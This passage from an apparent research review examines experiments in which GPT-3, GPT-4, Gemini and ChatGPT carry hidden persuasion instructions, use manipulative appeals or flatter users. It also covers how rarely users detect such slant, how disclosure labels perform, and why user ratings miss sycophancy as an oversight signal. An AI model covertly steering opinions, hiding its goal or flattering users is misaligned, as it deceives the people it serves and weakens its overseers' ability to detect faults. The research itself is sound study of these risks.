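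People also tend to think that persuasion works on others more than on themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. A voter who feels sure of seeing through a party's advertisements might still want them banned to protect gullible neighbours. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. The agents' denial is only half of the third-person effect, which also involves thinking that other people are easier to sway.

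### Autocomplete that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to another that it is bad. The model tended to go along with writers who argued strongly against its assigned view, so the researchers inserted a further hidden instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

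In a survey afterwards, 35% of the people who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Some people probably accepted suggestions to save time, since the assistant had the most effect on posts that people wrote quickly. But it also clearly affected people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

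Jakesch and colleagues then asked participants whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

| | Assistant shared the participant's opinion | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had influenced their argument | 34% | About 20% |

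People whose assistant opposed them noticed the slant three times as often, but were less likely to think it had influenced them. Perhaps noticing the slant made them confident that they had resisted it. They may also have been partly right, because they accepted fewer suggestions.

The low figures in the bottom row don't prove that everyone else was mistaken. The favourable assistant raised the share of people who approved of social media by 10 percentage points, so it must have changed the answers of at least 10 people in every hundred. Many of the others may have been right to say that it hadn't influenced them.

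But people also seem to have misremembered their original opinions. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked them what they had thought before the task. The groups should have given similar answers, since people were assigned to them at random, but the assistant shifted these recollections by 0.14 standard deviations. If someone's memory of an old opinion shifts along with the opinion, they will notice little change. This also makes the table slightly less precise, because the researchers used the recollections to determine whose opinion the assistant had shared.

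The question about balance was not ideal, since a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. Nobody used a fair assistant, so we don't know how often people would have called one slanted. People understandably missed the slant, since they saw one suggestion at a time. A single argument for social media is reasonable, and the imbalance shows only across many suggestions.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two similar experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, with 2,582 people in total. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before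 writing, which had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people with autocomplete who accepted none of the suggested words, and who therefore had especially good reason to think the tool hadn't influenced them.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks beforehand, so they didn't have to rely on participants' memories. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. Their opinions moved in the direction of the slant, while the control group's opinions didn't move. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

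Williams-Ceci suggests several possible explanations. People may infer what they believe from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. Writing may also make the AI's arguments come to mind more easily. In each case, the new opinion would feel like the writer's own.

### Partisan chatbots

Fisher and colleagues tested conversation instead of autocomplete. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, all based on GPT-3.5. The conservative one had hidden instructions to respond as "a radical right US Republican" but to avoid words such as "conservative". The researchers chose "radical" over "far right" partly because it made the slant in the answers less obvious.

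Each person had three conversations. Two were about obscure policies, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support. One conservative example is covenant marriage, which requires counselling before the wedding and restricts the grounds for divorce. In the other conversation, people played a mayor who had to divide spare money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then set the final amounts.

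Compared with the neutral chatbot, the liberal chatbot lowered support for the conservative policies among both Democrats and Republicans, and the conservative chatbot lowered both groups' support for the liberal policies. The conservative chatbot also raised Democrats' support for the conservative policies, but had no clear effect on Republicans' support, probably because they already agreed with those policies. The neutral chatbot made people more favourable to the liberal policies, and the liberal chatbot didn't raise support for them any more than the neutral one did.

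The budgets also changed. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot favored the other side.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups took about 8% of the budget away from the services their own party tends to favour and gave it to the others.

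After all three conversations, Fisher and colleagues asked whether the AI had been "biased in any way". Of the 188 people with a slanted chatbot, 101 (54%) said it probably or definitely had. Of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot, 17 (15%) wrongly called it biased. That number follows from figures in the study's appendix. In total, 195 people judged their chatbot correctly, and 101 of them had a slanted one, so the other 94 had the neutral one.

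These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 0.24 for lie detection and 0.48 for the chatbot that openly pushed sponsored books. The groups were fairly small, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.8 and 1.5, but people could clearly tell the slanted chatbots from the neutral one. But if only a tenth of chatbots were slanted, 28% of such accusations would be right.

Detection was probably easier than it would be in ordinary use, because the slant was extreme, people saw it in three conversations, and everyone in the study identified with a party. Participants also didn't have to say which way the chatbot was biased, so a Democrat who thought the conservative chatbot was biased towards liberals would count as having detected the slant.

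The neutral chatbot may not have been perfectly fair either, since it made people more favourable to the liberal policies. But Fisher and colleagues point out that these policies can appeal to both sides. The Lacey Act, for instance, protects wildlife with criminal penalties, which some conservatives may like.

### Did noticing help?

Fisher and colleagues found that noticing the bias had no significant effect on how much the chatbot influenced people, and conclude that those who recognised it "were influenced similarly to those who did not". The evidence for this is weak, as they partly acknowledge. They didn't randomly choose who would notice, so the people who did may have differed in other ways. They also asked about bias only after people had given their final answers. Someone might have noticed too late to resist, or might have resisted and then decided that the chatbot was biased because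 they kept disagreeing with it. And the researchers chose the sample size to detect the chatbots' influence, not differences between those who noticed and those who didn't.

There is a more basic problem with the analysis. Fisher and colleagues added a single term for detection to their statistical models. Such a term measures whether people who noticed ended up further to the left or right overall, and not whether their chatbot moved them less. Suppose that noticing halves the effect of slant, and that negative numbers are shifts to the left:

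| | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Noticed | −5 | +5 | 0 |

Noticing the slant protects people a lot in this example, but the averages are identical, so the single term would be zero. The effects cancel exactly only if the two chatbots are equally influential, but even if they aren't, the analysis could easily have missed real protection. A better analysis would compare people who noticed with people who didn't, separately for each chatbot. Even then, only an experiment that randomly makes some people aware of the slant could show that awareness protects them.

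The same problem affects the study's more hopeful finding, that knowing about AI slightly reduced the influence of slant. Democrats who said they knew more than most people about AI moved less towards the conservative policies, but this is an average across all three chatbots, so it could mean that they were more liberal on these policies to begin with. Requarth also describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

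### Slant through framing

Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each conversation to find out how the chatbots had influenced people's budgets. All three chatbots mostly appealed to values or authority, oversimplified consequences and repeated themselves. The differences between them fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers checked whether a sample of the labels was reasonable, but did not check for techniques that GPT-4 had missed.

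A user who looked for pushy tactics would have found about as many in the neutral chatbot as in the slanted ones. But the framing clearly differed, with the conservative chatbot talking more about security and safety and the liberal one more about fairness and economics. To notice this, the user would have to think about what the chatbot could have discussed instead.

One conversation shows how balanced a slanted chatbot can look. A Republican asked the conservative chatbot about zoning for apartment buildings and decided it sounded like a good idea because it would help people who can't afford to buy a home. The chatbot agreed that it could give renters more options, but added that some people worry about overcrowding, traffic and property values. The participant suggested that expensive apartments might cause fewer problems. The chatbot agreed again, but said that opponents see similar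 problems with those. The participant thanked it for raising points they hadn't considered and went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing. Both replies acknowledged the participant's point and attributed the objections to other people, but ended with an objection.

Framing can also shift readers' opinions when a chatbot has not been instructed to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. They then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 for people who read Wikipedia and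 3.57 for people who read the summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request.

A difference of 0.1 could mean that one reader in ten moved by a full point, or that everyone moved by an amount too small to notice. The researchers attribute it to a liberal lean in GPT-4o, but the comparison alone can't show that, because the Wikipedia entries might lean conservative. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal framing, its summaries moved readers of all political views to the left, while a conservative framing mainly moved readers who were already conservative. The researchers had chosen events that few people know well, so most readers had little chance of noticing what a summary played down.

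Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason looking for pushy tactics may not help. The study measured influence rather than detection, in 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

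In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both outperformed a set of cards with one-sided arguments. In the other two areas, instructions to manipulate made the model more persuasive on some measures. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. People may have recognised these appeals, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting. Either way, the absence of appeals to fear is poor evidence that a chatbot isn't influencing someone.

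The partisan chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by 2026. The experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro show that newer models also influence people, but those experiments don't give a d′ to compare with 1.1. The chatbots that sold books ran on leading models from early 2026, and people were much worse at detecting their slant. That may be because newer models are subtler, or because people look harder for bias in politics than in book recommendations.

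## Does telling people about the slant help?

Disclosure means telling listeners about an adviser's nature, interest, intent or known lean. Regulators often choose it over banning conflicts of interest, because it lets advisers carry on much as before. But it can fail or even backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers exaggerated more when listeners knew what the advisers stood to gain. With chatbots, the effect depends a lot on what is disclosed. In a 2026 experiment, telling people they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference to its influence, while showing them its instructions halved it.

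### What has to go right

A disclosure protects listeners only if they read it, believe it, know which way and how far the advice leans, and correct by that amount. Cain points out, in a dissertation with the same title as the 2005 paper, that the disclosure must also do no harm itself.

Experimenters make disclosures hard to miss, so when disclosure fails in the laboratory, the cause is usually something other than people skipping the small print. One cause is that people may not apply the information to their own adviser. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected.

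Knowing how far to correct is harder, because a disclosure reveals a conflict of interest but not how much it sways the adviser. Even experts struggle with this. *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial with reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them, but disclosure had no effect on any of their quality ratings. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) says the trial covered nearly 1,500 papers and suggests that reviewers lacked clear guidelines on how a conflict should change their evaluation.

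People may not correct for a slant even when they know its direction. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. But only about 28 students received each kind of warning, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

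### The coin jars

In the 2005 experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and were paid more for more accurate estimates. Some advisers were also paid more when the estimate was accurate. The rest were paid more when it was too high, and the researchers told only some of their estimators about this. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

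| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

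With disclosure, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Their advice rose by $4.00 and the estimates by only $1.33, so estimators resisted most of the increase but still ended up further from the truth.

With disclosure, the estimators' average estimate was almost exactly right. People tended to undervalue the jars, and the advisers' exaggeration happened to offset this on average, although many individual estimates were far too high or too low. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether estimators discounted the advice enough, since discounting it more could have made their estimates less accurate.

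A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Some advisers had to write out their conflict of interest by hand below their suggestion. Their suggestions were $51,562 above their private estimates, compared with $31,351 for advisers who didn't disclose the same conflict. Estimators took about $14,400 more off the advice after a disclosure, but the advice was about $19,300 higher. Estimators earned 87 cents per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it. This time they clearly discounted too little, because their average estimate was about $39,000 too high.

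In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examine two reasons why disclosure might lead advisers to exaggerate more. Advisers who expect listeners to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, and they may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Disclosure significantly increased advisers' exaggeration in both experiments. The evidence that it raised estimators' figures is weaker, because that rise could have been due to chance.

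### Following advice that one distrusts

Listeners may also follow slanted advice after a disclosure because refusing it feels rude. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers and had one advise the other on which of two dice lotteries to enter. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred the prizes in the first lottery, but most advisers got a prize only if the other person chose the second. Of the people these advisers counseled, 42% chose the worse lottery when the adviser kept quiet about this interest, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it.

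The people who heard about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more uncomfortable about turning the advice down. They seem to have taken the disclosure as a request for a favour. Even in a version with better prizes, where the top prize was a $50 voucher, disclosure raised the share choosing the worse lottery from 30% to 75%.

The pressure depended on who disclosed the conflict. In another of the experiments, 77% of people chose the worse lottery when the adviser told them about the conflict. This fell to 60% when the researchers told them instead, and to 43% when the researchers told them without the adviser knowing. Trust in the advice was about the same in all three groups. Choosing in private also reduced the pressure but didn't remove it. Among people who chose after the adviser had left, 42% picked the worse lottery with disclosure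 and 12% without it.

In *Insinuation Anxiety*, the same researchers describe a related fear, that refusing advice after a disclosure will signal distrust of the adviser. Someone using a chatbot alone has little reason to feel either pressure. In the Bayreuth fund experiment, for instance, disclosing the bank's interest did not measurably change its chatbot's influence.

### When disclosure does little, and when it helps

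Other researchers have found less harm. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers didn't find deception more acceptable after a disclosure. In an American trial described in *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, patients received letters about their doctors' conflicts of interest. The letters didn't change patients' trust overall, but about a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more, perhaps because they saw industry payments as a sign of expertise.

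Disclosure seems more useful to people who can get advice elsewhere. The law professor Robertson repeated and extended the coin-jar experiment and found that disclosure improved people's performance when unbiased advisers were also available. That makes sense, because someone who can switch advisers doesn't need to work out how slanted the first one's advice is.

Disclosure can also change what advisers do. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that it can help when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. An adviser who must reveal a commission may prefer to give it up. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah therefore expect disclosure to help more through its effect on the people who must disclose than through its effect on those who receive the disclosure. Deck and Tracy add in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when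 advisers compete for clients.

### Four kinds of chatbot disclosure

Three experiments published in 2026 tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot is an AI, that it intends to persuade them, that it tends to flatter, or that it leans towards a political party. In the table, "influence" means the change in people's opinions, except for the flattery warning, where it means their belief that they were in the right in a quarrel.

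| What people learned about the chatbot | Experiment | Change in its influence |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| It is an AI with instructions to persuade them | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by half |
| It may agree with them even when they are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | None detected |
| It may have biases, with no direction given | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
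| It may be biased against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down by 23% |
| The same, with details of its maker's political ties | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down by 28% |

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

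Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the instructions. The data rule out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards, but nearly 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Almost everyone in every group also knew they were talking to an AI.

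Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. A label identifying the chatbot as AI again had no detectable effect. Other participants read a warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and some also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being. Both versions of the warning lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. Neither significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends.

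Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. These two effects may differ less than that suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations with the basic warning and 0.09 with the longer one, close to the 0.11 fall in how objective they rated the chatbot. The results are compatible with a true fall in that belief of up to about 0.2. Willingness to make amends, however, hardly changed. A more cautious reading is that the warnings had little effect on either how people saw the chatbot or how much it influenced them.

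In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it. Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their party. Others read the same warning, read about political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

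Agreement with the misconception, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the shorter party warning and 0.86 with the longer one. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference.

### Why some of them worked

The simplest explanation is that a disclosure works when it contains new information. People already knew that the chatbot was an AI, but not what instructions it had. However, the readers who saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels before choosing books also had new information, and more than half still picked a sponsored book. The British participants may also have had a clue to the slant without the instructions, because the researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

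Knowing the direction of the slant might also help, which would explain why the party warnings worked and the general warning about bias didn't. But people who got the sycophancy warning were told the direction too, namely that the chatbot might side with them. To correct for that, they would have had to doubt their own position in a quarrel while the chatbot reassured them. They felt just as understood and cared for with the warning as without it, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's influence may work through such feelings.

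A third possibility is that people resist when they see the chatbot as an opponent. Those who read the longer party warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. The British participants who saw the instructions also argued back more, although they were no angrier. A flattering chatbot doesn't look like an opponent, because it agrees with the user.

The party experiment helps show whether people warned about a lean correct for it or resist the source as a political opponent. If a Republican who supports rent control, a policy more popular on the left, reads that ChatGPT leans left, ChatGPT's argument against rent control should be more convincing because it goes against the supposed lean. Readers likewise learn more when the New York Times endorses a Republican than when it endorses a Democrat. But the party warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive even among people whose misconception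 went against their own party's position, which suggests that they were mostly resisting an opponent.

None of these experiments varied novelty, direction and opposition separately. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell whether people reacted to the chatbot's position, its method or the instruction to conceal its goal. The instruction may have mattered a lot. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Telling people that a chatbot was instructed to hide its goal comes close to that, and few companies would want to publish such an instruction.

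The chatbot also couldn't react to the disclosure, because its software had no information about which label people saw. In the coin-jar experiment, much of the harm came from advisers reacting to disclosure. A campaign that had to publish its instructions might instruct its chatbot to push harder or to address people's suspicions at the start, and disclosure might then not cut the chatbot's influence by half.

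### The cost to good advice

A warning can also make people reject advice that is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists and was instructed not to invent evidence. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned their misconception completely, compared with 22% of those given the longer party warning.

The warnings themselves used true statements chosen to mislead. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group saw only the fact that would make it suspicious. A politician could use the same method to try to get voters to ignore a fair chatbot.

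Disclosure can also reduce trust in honest human advisers. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020), clients trusted advisers less after learning of a conflict of interest, even when the advice was good. The exception was a doctor who advised against a test that would have earned a fee. Disclosure increased trust in that case because patients could see that the advice went against the doctor's interest.

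The Bayreuth fund experiment gives a rough idea of when a general warning would be worthwhile. Good advice from the neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by 30. Suppose a warning halved both effects. The share of correct choices would then be 11.5 points lower after good advice and 15 points higher after bad advice than without the warning, so putting it on every chatbot would help investors overall only if more than 43% of chatbots promoted the worse fund. A warning that appeared only on slanted chatbots would not weaken the effect of good advice, but someone would have to identify those chatbots.

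### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) lists the four areas it covers. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people concerned. Organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest must generally disclose this.

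The European Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026. They are non-binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they should shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The duties could take effect without the guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) planned to adopt formally once all the translations were ready.

According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the duties should help people recognise AI and reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. A label may well help people recognise AI when they would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. But labels did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence in either experiment that tested them. According to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (2026), providers don't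 have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is obvious. That exception might well cover the British experiment, where at least 98% of people knew this without a label.

These results are too narrow to show that Article 50 is useless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model on British adults, using policies on which people had proved fairly easy to persuade. They point out that their results don't apply to social media feeds, where readers may not know that an AI wrote a post. But a user who learns only that a chatbot is an AI still doesn't know whether it is being used to sell a fund or win a vote, and Article 50 doesn't require companies to reveal this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model. Those rules require advertisers to name their sponsors, although they don't govern chatbots.

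A duty to reveal a chatbot's instructions might also change how companies behave. In the British experiment, people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so a campaign would have a reason to drop the instructions it least wanted to publish. But a dishonest company could publish false instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company can disclose only the slant it knows about, and a chatbot can pick up an unintended slant from its training data.

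## User ratings and complaints as an oversight signal

The cheapest way for a company to look for unintended slant in its chatbot is to read users' ratings and complaints. These are an oversight signal, meaning information that the people responsible for an AI system use to check whether it behaves as it should. User feedback works well for faults that users can see, such as code that crashes, but much less well for slant, because users often miss slant, sometimes complain about fair answers, and tend to like answers that agree with them. Among more than half a million rated conversations with the chatbot Claude, those that could have distorted users' beliefs, values or actions received above-average approval from users.

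### How ratings reach a model

Most chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this feedback can be used in training. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written specification, and whether users like it.

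People can't rate every response a model writes in training. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), developers therefore often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward.

Ratings also help companies decide whether to release a model. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people who still have the old one.

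By 2026, besides using ratings, developers generated training examples from written specifications and used AI models to grade answers and conversations. But Sharma and colleagues say human feedback still plays a central role. Automated graders may also share its flaws, since a preference model is trained on people's choices and can reproduce their mistakes.

### The argument for relying on users

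The argument for using this feedback to find slant has four premises:

1. Users notice when advice is slanted.
2. Users who notice slant rate the advice down or report it.
3. Users complain less when advice is fair.
4. Any remaining errors average out over many users.

If all four were true, a company could find slant by watching its ratings and reading its complaints. These conditions only have to hold well enough for slanted advice to draw more complaints than fair advice, since a company with millions of users can miss most of the evidence and still find the slant.

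### Do users notice, and do they say so?

Users notice some kinds of slant much better than others. About 54% of people called a strongly partisan chatbot biased, but only 14.6% reported bias when a chatbot hid its attempts to sell them a book. People mostly thought chatbots instructed to take their side were unbiased. User ratings and complaints are therefore more likely to expose crude political slant than hidden advertising or flattery.

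User complaints can alert a company to slant even if most users don't notice it. Suppose a chatbot plays down a drug's side effects in 50,000 conversations, and one user in a thousand is a pharmacist who knows better. The company could then hear from 50 experts. But pharmacists rarely need to ask a chatbot about side effects, so experts will be scarcest in the conversations where slant does the most harm.

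Users who notice slant may also not report it. The 14.6% who said yes (95% confidence interval 11.2% to 18.1%) did so when Salvi and colleagues asked them directly. Ordinary users aren't asked, and presumably fewer of them would raise the matter unprompted.

Some people in the Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's flattery enjoyed it and did not want to report it. Noshin and colleagues describe others who stopped chatting with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. Many thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Someone who believes that has little reason to report the flattery to OpenAI.

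When dissatisfied users leave, ratings can rise even though the chatbot hasn't improved. Suppose 15 in every 100 users notice slant and click thumbs-down, and 80% of the other 85 click thumbs-up. The approval rate is 68%, and it rises to 80% if the 15 stop using the chatbot.

A thumbs-down takes a single click and doesn't require the user to accuse anyone, so some people who would never send the company a written complaint should still use it. But the company can't tell from the click alone whether the user objected to slant, a factual mistake or a refusal to help.

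### What one complaint is worth

In at least some experiments, users complain less about fair advice than about slanted advice. In the political experiment, only 15% of people called the neutral chatbot biased. But when slant is rare, most complaints are still about fair advice.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are slanted. Users complain about 14.6% of these, as in the book experiment, and about 10% of fair conversations. The 10% is an assumption, but it is close to the 10.7% of people who reported bias in the chatbot that described every book neutrally. In 100,000 conversations, the company would see:

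| | Slanted conversations | Fair conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Complaints | 292 | 9,800 | 10,092 |

Only 292 of the 10,092 complaints are about conversations that were slanted. A complaint therefore raises the probability that a conversation was slanted from 2% to 2.9%. With the 54% hit rate for the partisan chatbots and a 15% false-alarm rate, a complaint would raise that probability to about 7%.

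Real users complain far less often than this, but that alone wouldn't change the proportion of complaints that are correct. If only one in twenty of these people wrote in, there would be about 15 correct complaints and 490 mistaken ones.

Making it harder to complain wouldn't help much either. A long form might deter everyone except people who feel sure an answer was slanted, and so cut false alarms from 10% to 1%. But because d′ in this example is only 0.23, the hit rate would also fall, to about 1.8%, and still only 3.5% of complaints would be right.

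Complaints are more useful in bulk. Suppose an update increases the share of slanted conversations from 2% to 20%. The complaint rate would rise only from 10.1% to 10.9%, but with about 11,000 conversations per version, which a popular chatbot reaches very quickly, that rise would be twice its standard error.

This works only if users' suspicion stays constant. If a news story about biased AI raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 11%, complaints would increase more than they did after the update. An A/B test largely solves this problem, because people using the old and new versions see the same news.

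A company can also learn more from complaints that name what the advice favoured. The few readers who noticed the hidden advertising could usually pick out the sponsored books. If a real chatbot promoted the same book to everyone, that book's title would soon stand out among the complaints. Complaints about flattery show no such pattern, because flattery favours something different in every conversation.

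### Errors that users share

Averaging many ratings removes the errors that differ from one user to the next. One person may rate an answer too low because they are in a bad mood, and another too high because their football team has just won. We can write a rating as

rating = quality of the answer + shared error + individual error

When many people rate an answer, their independent errors shrink in the average, just as an adviser's ordinary errors do over many results. Adding more raters doesn't reduce the error they share.

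Suppose a balanced answer deserves 4 points out of 5 and a flattering one deserves 3.5. Individual ratings are typically off by 1 point. If people enjoy the flattery enough to add 0.7 points, the flattering answer will average 4.2. The table shows how often the balanced answer would get the higher average.

| People rating each answer | Without the shared error | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
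| 1 | 64% | 44% |
| 25 | 96% | 24% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Under 0.001% |

More ratings make the company more confident whether or not raters share the error, but if they do, it becomes confident that the worse answer is better. If it asked only one person, it would be right 44% of the time.

Some errors that groups of users share can still cancel out. If the raters are politically balanced, for example, opposing partisans' complaints about the same text may offset each other. But nearly everyone likes to be agreed with, so no opposing group offsets that preference.

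Researchers had identified this problem by 2023. Sharma and colleagues cite a study from that year, also led by Mrinank Sharma, which found that people's preferences between answers favor agreement with the user and so can encourage sycophancy. How far this explains sycophancy in newer models is still disputed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which rejects this explanation in its title, measures sycophancy at different points in training by testing whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, echo users' opinions and protect users' self-image. Even if sycophancy begins elsewhere in training, ratings can't reveal it as long as users rate sycophantic answers highly.

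### Half a million ratings of Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for this problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They started with 1.5 million from one week in December 2025. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

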